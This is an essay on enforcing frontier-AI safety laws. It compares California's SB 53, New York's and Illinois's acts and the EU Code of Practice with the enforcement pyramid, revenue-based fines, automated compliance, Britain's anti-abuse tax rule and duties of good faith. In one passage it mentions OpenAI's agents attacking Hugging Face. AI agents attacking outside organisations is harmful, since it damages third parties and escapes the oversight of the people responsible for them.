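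AI developers share a risk to some extent, since a disaster at one company could bring harsh rules for all of them. But most electricity companies in the 1980s were regional monopolies that could pass safety costs on to their customers. They could also let a neighbouring company's engineers inspect their plants without losing business. OpenAI would understandably be reluctant to let Google's engineers inspect its unreleased models. Independent testers could replace rival engineers, and chief executives could still see each other's ratings. A regulator with the power to shut a plant would be harder to copy.

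### The enforcement pyramid

Regulators need such a threat even if they prefer to be friendly, as Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). If an agency punishes every mistake, well-meaning companies become defensive and stop sharing information. If it only ever persuades, cynical companies take advantage. They therefore proposed a pyramid of responses, with the most common at the bottom:

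1. The regulator talks to the company and tries to persuade it to fix the problem.
2. If that fails, it sends a formal warning.
3. It imposes a civil penalty, such as a fine.
4. It brings criminal charges.
5. It suspends the company's licence.
6. It revokes the licence.

The regulator normally starts with the mildest measure, escalates when a company refuses to cooperate, and eases off when the company improves. Companies know how harsh the penalties can get, so most cases should end with a conversation or a letter. A regulator whose only penalty is enormous is in a weaker position, because nobody believes it would use that penalty for a minor breach.

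California's enforcement pyramid is very short. The Attorney General can talk to a developer and send a letter, but the next and last step under SB 53 is a fine of at most $1 million. The Attorney General also can't escalate unless the developer has broken the law, and a developer with a weak biology test may not have broken it.

In New York and Illinois, a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file, a rule that looks like the top of the pyramid. But the statement mostly lists owners, addresses and contacts, and the texts from the New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly set the penalty for not filing it at $1,000 a day. A developer could ignore the duty for a year for $365,000 plus its unpaid fees. The EU comes closest to the full pyramid, since the Commission can request information, demand safety measures, impose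 large fines and restrict or withdraw a model from the market.

Ayres and Braithwaite also proposed "enforced self-regulation", in which each company writes its own rules, the regulator sends them back if they are too weak, and breaking the approved rules is a violation. California's SB 53 is very similar but leaves out the step where the regulator sends back weak rules.

The evidence for the enforcement pyramid comes mostly from case histories and surveys. Vibeke Lehmann Nielsen and Christine Parker tested it on Australian companies that had faced competition and consumer investigations, and found only partial support. To use the pyramid, a regulator also needs staff who deal with the same companies often enough to tell which are cooperating and which are stalling.

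### How much the fines are worth

Press reports put OpenAI's 2025 revenue at about $13 billion, or $36 million a day. Suppose the company could save $10 million by skipping safety work it had promised, with a 10% chance that regulators would catch it and win the maximum fine. The table shows what it would expect to pay.

| Law | Maximum for a first violation | Time OpenAI needs to earn that much | Expected fine at 10% | Violations needed to cancel out the saving |
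|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million | 40 minutes | $100,000 | 100 |
| New York or Illinois | $1 million, then $3 million for each later one | 40 minutes | $100,000 | 34 |
| EU | $390 million | 11 days | $39 million | 1 |

The last column assumes that regulators either catch all the violations together or miss them all. Hiring more investigators wouldn't be enough in California, because even if detection were certain, the fine for one violation would be only $1 million, and the developer would still be $9 million better off. In the EU, the same 10% chance of a $100 million fine, about a quarter of the maximum, would cancel out the saving.

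The real difference is probably smaller than the one in the table, because regulators seldom impose the maximum fine. A company that breaks its own framework would also suffer bad publicity, lose some staff time to an investigation and perhaps lose customers, whatever the fine. But those consequences depend on how serious people think the breach is, and a $1 million limit on fines doesn't make it look very serious.

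Under a law like SB 53, higher fines would also give lawyers more reason to write "may" in a framework. California would need to set some minimum content for frameworks before raising the penalty.

### Can AI make strict rules cheap?

Developers would have less reason to do only the minimum if doing more cost little. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) argue in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* that AI will increasingly do compliance work. It could run safety tests, look for weaknesses in other models, watch for incidents, draft transparency reports and answer regulators' questions. The two agree on this even though they say they are generally on opposite sides of the debate about how much to regulate AI.

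One proposal is to pass some rules now that take effect only once AI can handle most of the compliance work. An example is a law requiring permission to export models that would make it much easier for an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. Human experts currently do much of the testing for this, and a small company might not be able to afford it. The law would take effect a month after the government found a tool that could identify such models for at most $10,000 each, with false positive and false negative rates of no more than 1%. These figures are only illustrative.

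Models might learn to help make pathogens before any tool could reliably detect that ability, and O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that the law would then come too late. They also list burdens that AI agents can't remove, such as guarding a data centre, getting human judgement where a rule requires it, or waiting out a fixed delay before release. They expect more of the compliance burden to remain than does the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who has predicted that it will soon be just a memory.

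Delay may be the biggest of these costs. If a new model would raise OpenAI's 2025 revenue by 10%, holding it back for a month would cost roughly $108 million in sales, however cheap the tests were. Automated safety work also costs money because it can use a lot of computing power, as OpenAI's expanded monitoring does.

AI also makes minimal compliance easier. New York requires developers to describe their practices "in detail", but a language model can produce 200 pages in an afternoon. Officials can therefore no longer treat a long and careful document as even weak evidence that somebody worked on the problem. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest fewer inspections, or a presumption of compliance, for developers that properly use approved compliance tools. That would need strong protection against developers manipulating the tools, because a developer knows its own model better than the tool's maker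 does.

Automation would help most if it made tests cheap for outsiders to repeat. If rerunning a developer's biology test cost $10,000, a regulator could afford to recheck every release, as the engineering colleges rechecked the work of Gujarat's auditors.

### Evidence and staff

Of these tools, only independent audits and inspections have good causal evidence behind them. California's workplace safety agency chose some of its inspections at random, and David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson reported in 2012 that injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces compared with similar uninspected ones. Short and Toffel similarly found that companies were more likely to keep their promises to police themselves when they were regularly inspected.

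| Tool | Best evidence | What the government needs |
|---|---|---|
| Audits by assigned, centrally paid auditors | A randomised experiment | People to assign auditors and arrange rechecks, plus penalties for bad results |
| Audits by auditors the firm chooses | The same experiment, which found widespread false reports | Experts who can spot a bad audit |
| Random inspections | A comparison based on random selection | Many trained inspectors |
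| The Justice Department's questions | Prosecutors' experience | Investigators with access to internal records |
| Reward programmes | Official reviews, mostly critical | Staff to check members before and after they join |
| Peer review | One industry's history | Few staff for the reviews, but a regulator that can shut a firm down |
| Enforcement pyramid | Case histories and surveys | Experienced staff in regular contact with firms |
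| Fines based on revenue | Mostly economic reasoning | Staff who can prove a violation |
| Automated compliance | Forecasts and early commercial use | Experts who can test the tools |

AI agencies, including the EU's AI Office, don't have enough of the staff that most of these tools require. Illinois made an emergency management agency responsible for much of its law. Assigned auditors would suit such agencies best, because the state could use outside technical expertise while controlling who did the work and who checked it. The state would still need a few people who could tell when something was missing from an auditor's report.

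## Can a law require good faith?

A law can't easily require good motives, but it can require the conduct that someone with good motives would choose. British tax law and financial regulation are both meant to do this. SB 53 and the RAISE Act mention good faith mainly to excuse honest mistakes, and the EU's Code of Practice mentions it as a guide to interpreting its text.

### An excuse for honest mistakes

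SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also covers what large developers say about following their own frameworks. The ban doesn't apply to a statement "made in good faith" that was also "reasonable under the circumstances", according to Public.Law's copy of the section. New York's act has the same exception. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists California's exception among the changes legislators made to address opponents' concerns.

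Suppose a developer announces that its filters block 99% of requests for help with biological weapons, but they block only 91%. Whether the law excuses the mistake depends on how the developer got the 99% figure.

| Where the 99% came from | Good faith? | Reasonable? | Excused? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A careful test with a scoring error that was very hard to spot | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A test of last year's model, which staff assumed still applied | Yes | No | No |
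| A consultant's report that looked sound, though the safety team had already told the chief executive the true figure | No | Arguably | No |

Requiring only sincerity would give developers a reason not to check their claims, while requiring only reasonableness could let a developer defend a claim it knew was false by citing a respectable-looking report. A judge might also find the third statement unreasonable, however, since the circumstances include what the chief executive knew. Neither act specifies whose belief counts when the marketing department trusts a figure that an engineer knows is wrong.

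The good-faith exception covers only statements. Under both the New York State Senate's text and California's law, a company that breaks its own framework commits a separate violation, which good faith doesn't excuse. So if OpenAI's disputed promise about GPT-5.3-Codex had been in its legal framework, an honest misreading of it could have excused OpenAI for telling the public that it had complied, but would not have excused the breach itself.

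SB 53 also uses "good faith" to help whistleblowers. A large developer must let employees who work on these risks report concerns anonymously inside the company, and those employees need only believe in good faith that there is a danger or a violation. An employee who goes to the Attorney General needs "reasonable cause" for that belief, which is harder to show.

### Reading the Code by its purpose

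In the introduction to the EU Code's Safety and Security chapter, signatories recognise that they must interpret every commitment "in light of the objective to assess and mitigate systemic risks". The introduction, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, adds that this is particularly important because AI develops so quickly.

This could affect how one of the vaguer measures is applied, which requires lighter tests during development at "appropriate trigger points". A signatory can define these by time, computing power or stage of development, among other things. A provider might choose the last day of training as its only trigger point. That fits the words, but it would not reveal that a model had become dangerous two months earlier, while staff were already using it. Someone reading the measure by its purpose would conclude that one trigger point was not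 appropriate.

The words "good faith" apply more narrowly, only to Appendix 1, which helps providers identify the systemic risks they must consider. Where the appendix is unclear, signatories should interpret it in good faith, considering the likelihood and severity of the harm and the Act's definition of systemic risk. A provider unsure whether a new kind of large-scale fraud belongs on its list should ask how much damage the fraud could do, rather than search the appendix for wording that excludes it.

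Reading the chapter by its purpose can also favour the provider. The chapter doesn't require providers to repeat assessments that are still appropriate, and it encourages other methods that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently. A provider could use either point honestly or as an excuse to do less. The paragraph on interpretation helps only if the AI Office is willing to disagree with a provider's reading.

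The AI Office promised to be lenient at first. Inside Global Tech (2025), a blog by the law firm Covington, quotes the answers that the Commission published with the Code in July 2025. If signatories do not carry out every commitment immediately, then until 2 August 2026 the office "will not consider" them to have broken their commitments and "will not reproach them for violating the AI Act". It will treat them as acting in good faith and work with them towards full compliance.

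A later version is more guarded. It omits the date and the promise not to reproach such signatories under the Act. According to the European Commission's FAQ, the office "will not necessarily consider" them to have broken their commitments. The office still treats them as acting in good faith, and it gives cybersecurity as an example of something that takes time to set up.

The later wording is better because it lets the office stop treating a company as acting in good faith if the company isn't trying. Under the first version, a company could sign, do very little for a year and still count as acting in good faith. The difference could matter if the Commission opens proceedings against OpenAI, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, before the original promise ran out. But that promise applied to measures a signatory was still putting in place, so OpenAI would have to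 argue that, a year after the Code came out, it was still implementing the safeguards that failed.

### The British rule against abusive tax schemes

Minimal compliance has a long and fairly respectable history in tax law. In 1929 a Scottish judge, Lord Clyde, said that nobody had any obligation, moral or otherwise, to arrange their affairs so that the tax authorities could take as much as possible. *General anti-abuse rule (GAAR) guidance* (2020), from the British tax authority HMRC, quotes and rejects this view, stating that "Taxation is not to be treated as a game".

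Under the anti-abuse rule, which dates from 2013, the authority must first show that one could reasonably conclude that a tax advantage was one of the main purposes of an arrangement. This is easy, because plenty of ordinary financial planning would qualify. The authority must then show that the arrangement was abusive, meaning that it "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action".

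Lawyers call the second part the double reasonableness test. The tax authority succeeds only if nobody could reasonably defend the scheme, so the taxpayer wins if the judge thinks the scheme is unreasonable but accepts that a sensible person could disagree. In *The draft GAAR* (2012), the law firm Clifford Chance explained that the test was meant to be hard for the authority to meet, but doubted that the draft wording would make it so, given how courts had treated reasonableness before.

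Judges look at whether the result fits the principles behind the tax law, whether the arrangement included contrived or abnormal steps, and whether the aim was to exploit a shortcoming in the law. They can also consider established practice at the time. Before the authority makes a final decision to apply the rule, it must ask an independent panel whether the arrangement was reasonable. The courts must consider the panel's opinion but can disagree with it.

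The authority has used the rule quite heavily against a narrow range of schemes. Tax Adviser's *A review of cases that have gone to the GAAR panel* (2022) counted 19 published opinions, at least 80% of them about contrived ways of paying employees or directors. Many people had bought the same schemes, so the authority had applied the opinions in over 3,700 notices. The penalty can reach 60% of the tax advantage.

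It's harder to tell whether the rule has deterred anyone. The panel published six opinions in 2019–20 and two in 2020–21, but the pandemic probably explains part of that fall. The rule evidently hasn't stopped people from selling schemes for disguising pay. In August 2026, thirteen years after the rule was introduced, the government published another opinion from the GAAR Advisory Panel (2026), again rejecting such a scheme.

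A 2022 case shows a limit of the anti-abuse rule. A company had lent £10.8 million to its main shareholder, and failure to repay the loan on time would have triggered a tax charge. Shortly before each deadline, the shareholder repaid the company with money borrowed from the company's own subsidiary. Out-Law (2022) reports that the panel thought the arrangements "clearly set out to defeat the policy objectives" of the law. It still decided for the taxpayer, which it had never done before. Parliament had left loans from other companies in the same group out of the law, and the panel considered this omission too big and obvious for the anti-abuse rule to repair.

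A similar rule would catch some tricks under the AI laws. New York requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a model, but giving outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate it doesn't count as deployment. A developer might sell 50,000 customers "evaluation access" for a year and publish no report. That is a contrived step with an obvious purpose, and an anti-abuse rule would deal with it easily. (A court might reject it anyway, since the exclusion depends on the primary purpose.)

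A thin framework is a different problem because the developer usually does little rather than taking a contrived step. If several large companies write that they "may" consult outside experts, each can call this established practice. California's legislators also knowingly left out audits and a required level of safety. Those omissions are at least as big and obvious as the one about group loans, so judges would probably leave them for the legislature to fix.

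### The duty to treat customers well

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers, has gone further. Its Consumer Duty has applied since July 2023 to products on sale and since July 2024 to older ones. A firm must act to deliver good outcomes for ordinary customers. It must also act in good faith towards them, avoid causing them foreseeable harm, and help them pursue their financial objectives.

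The FCA defines good faith as conduct that is honest, fair and open, and consistent with what customers can reasonably expect. If a bank lets people open an account in two minutes but makes them phone three times to close it, the regulator doesn't need to find out whether anyone at the bank meant to trap them. Firms must collect evidence on how customers fare, and their boards must review it at least once a year.

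The clearest example of the FCA putting pressure on firms in this period is guaranteed asset protection insurance, which covers the difference between what someone paid for a car and what it is worth when an accident destroys it. The FCA found that insurers were paying out only 6% of premiums in claims, while some paid up to 70% in commission to the businesses that sold the policies. It warned the insurers in September 2023. By February 2024, firms with about 80% of the market had agreed to pause sales, and some later returned with better terms.

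But the Consumer Duty doesn't deserve all the credit, because insurers already had to follow older rules on fair value. There is also no comparison group of British firms without the duty. It's therefore too early to say how much the duty has improved what customers get, although the insurance case suggests that an open duty can change products quickly when the regulator has good figures.

The FCA had two advantages that an AI regulator would lack. It could calculate the share of premiums that went to claims, and anyone could see that 6% was low. No similar number measures how well a developer has looked for dangerous abilities. The FCA also has several thousand staff, far more than the EU's AI Office.

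### When only the general law applies

Some general laws impose duties even where a more specific law imposes none. New York's act and SB 53 both leave these duties and their remedies in place, and California has already used older laws in its suit against OpenAI. Contract law may also help. American courts read a duty of good faith into every contract, so a customer might have a claim if a developer used a technicality to withhold what it had promised. But this duty protects only the other party to the contract, and most of the people an AI disaster might kill have no contract with the developer.

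Company law may be more useful. Directors of companies incorporated in Delaware, which include OpenAI and Anthropic, must make a good-faith effort to oversee the company's most serious risks. In 2015 contaminated ice cream made by Blue Bell killed three people. A shareholder sued the directors, and in 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let the case, *Marchand v. Barnhill*, go ahead. According to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee and no regular schedule for discussing food safety, and its minutes didn't show that managers had passed on alarming inspection results.

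The company argued that it had followed food-safety regulations. The court answered that following them didn't show that the directors were monitoring safety themselves. So minimal compliance with a safety law may not protect a board that has never looked at the risk. Shareholders brought a similar case against Boeing's directors over the 737 MAX. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

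This duty is still a weak substitute for a safety law. Directors owe it to the company and its shareholders, not to the public. Courts rarely find violations, and a board that sets up a mediocre system and pays some attention to it will usually win. An AI developer's board would need a safety committee that meets and keeps minutes, but it could meet the duty even if the committee's judgments were mostly wrong.

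### Do the words change how people behave?

Legislators might hope that mentioning good faith in a law would make people try harder, even without much enforcement. Boussalis, Feldman and Smith (2017) tested this in *Experimental Analysis of the Effect of Standards on Compliance and Performance* by asking people to edit a document. The instructions were either general or detailed, and only some mentioned good faith. Some participants also knew that somebody would review their work. There were eight groups, one for each combination of these conditions.

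The task let the researchers measure compliance separately from performance. An editor who corrects only the kinds of mistake the instructions mention has complied, but one who also clarifies a confusing paragraph has performed better. The researchers expected detailed instructions combined with a review to improve compliance but damage performance and trust. They expected detailed instructions to help more when combined with an appeal to good faith, which would strengthen people's sense of commitment while the instructions told them what to do.

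The researchers' main finding was that people with detailed instructions performed better than people with a vague standard. They connect this to the task, since editors need to know what the client wants. In their summary, they credit the improvement to the detail rather than to the appeal to good faith.

That is a reason to doubt that adding the words "in good faith" to SB 53 would achieve much by itself. It also challenges the common worry that detailed rules make people stop thinking. But AI developers know more about testing their models than the people writing the instructions do, so detailed instructions might help them less than they helped these participants. Compared with someone editing a document in an experiment, developers also have much more to gain by doing less.

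### Giving fair warning

Companies can reasonably object that they won't know in advance what a duty of good faith requires. *The GAAR*, by the law firm Macfarlanes, says that businesses had long feared a general tax rule because it would depend on guessing "what Parliament would have done". American courts can also strike down a law that is too vague to give people fair warning, although they tolerate more vagueness when the law regulates businesses and carries only civil penalties.

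The British tax rule deals with this partly by giving taxpayers the benefit of the doubt. HMRC also publishes a long series of worked examples, some abusive and some not. An AI regulator could do the same. It might publish an invented framework with a biology test that no model has ever failed, explain why this would violate the duty, and then show a cheap test that would be acceptable. Some developers would copy the acceptable example and do no more, but this would still be better than a framework that requires nothing.

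A vague duty also gives officials room to go after companies they dislike. A governor feuding with one developer could accuse it of lacking good faith while ignoring another developer with a worse framework. This danger influenced the design of the British rule. REF's *Tackling Tax Avoidance*, a case study written for Britain's national assessment of university research, reports that the Oxford tax law scholar Judith Freedman had proposed combining a broad principle with a formal procedure that limited officials' discretion. The rule's independent panel came out of that approach.

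A panel on AI safety would be harder to staff than a tax panel. Britain has many tax experts who don't work for the taxpayer in question, but a large share of the people who understand frontier models work for the few companies that make them, used to, or would like to. The panel could still publish its reasons, and a court would make the final decision.

### Judging conduct instead of motives

Proving what a company wanted is difficult, and a company with thousands of employees may not have one motive. The tax rule avoids the question by looking at purpose "viewed objectively". If someone moves money through three companies in a day and ends up where they started, but without a tax bill, a judge can infer the purpose from the transactions without a confession.

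An investigator could use similar comparisons for AI. Suppose a developer gives its model software tools and 100 attempts at each problem on a coding test, then advertises the score. On its biology test, it gives the same model no tools and one attempt. The developer clearly knows how to get the best out of the model, but doesn't try when a high score would be inconvenient. Behn and colleagues exposed the German banks in much the same way, by comparing estimates that affected capital with estimates that didn't.

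Other comparisons would need only ordinary records. The developer may have repeated every test the model failed and none that it passed. It may have asked for two weeks of safety work and then released the model after four days. Such conduct may have an innocent explanation, which the developer should have a chance to give. But the argument would be about what it did and why that was sensible. The Justice Department's criteria for compliance programmes already direct prosecutors towards this kind of evidence.

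Legislators could combine this with the tax rule's generous standard. A framework might violate the law only if no reasonable developer trying to prevent a catastrophe could consider it adequate. A company would probably pass if it tested its models thoroughly but only with its own staff, since sensible people disagree about how much outside testers add. It would probably fail if it kept using a biology test after its own staff had reported that the test couldn't detect a dangerous model.

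A duty like this would therefore eliminate only the worst frameworks. It could also make companies more guarded. Lawyers would tell engineers to raise concerns by phone, because a worried email might later prove bad faith. Treating missing records as evidence against the company, as the Delaware court did with Blue Bell's minutes, would discourage that. Some companies would then produce reassuring records that nobody uses, so investigators would have to compare them with budgets, test logs and release dates.

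At present, a Californian developer might not have those logs, because SB 53's record-keeping rule for redacted passages doesn't cover test results or a record of who decided to release a model.
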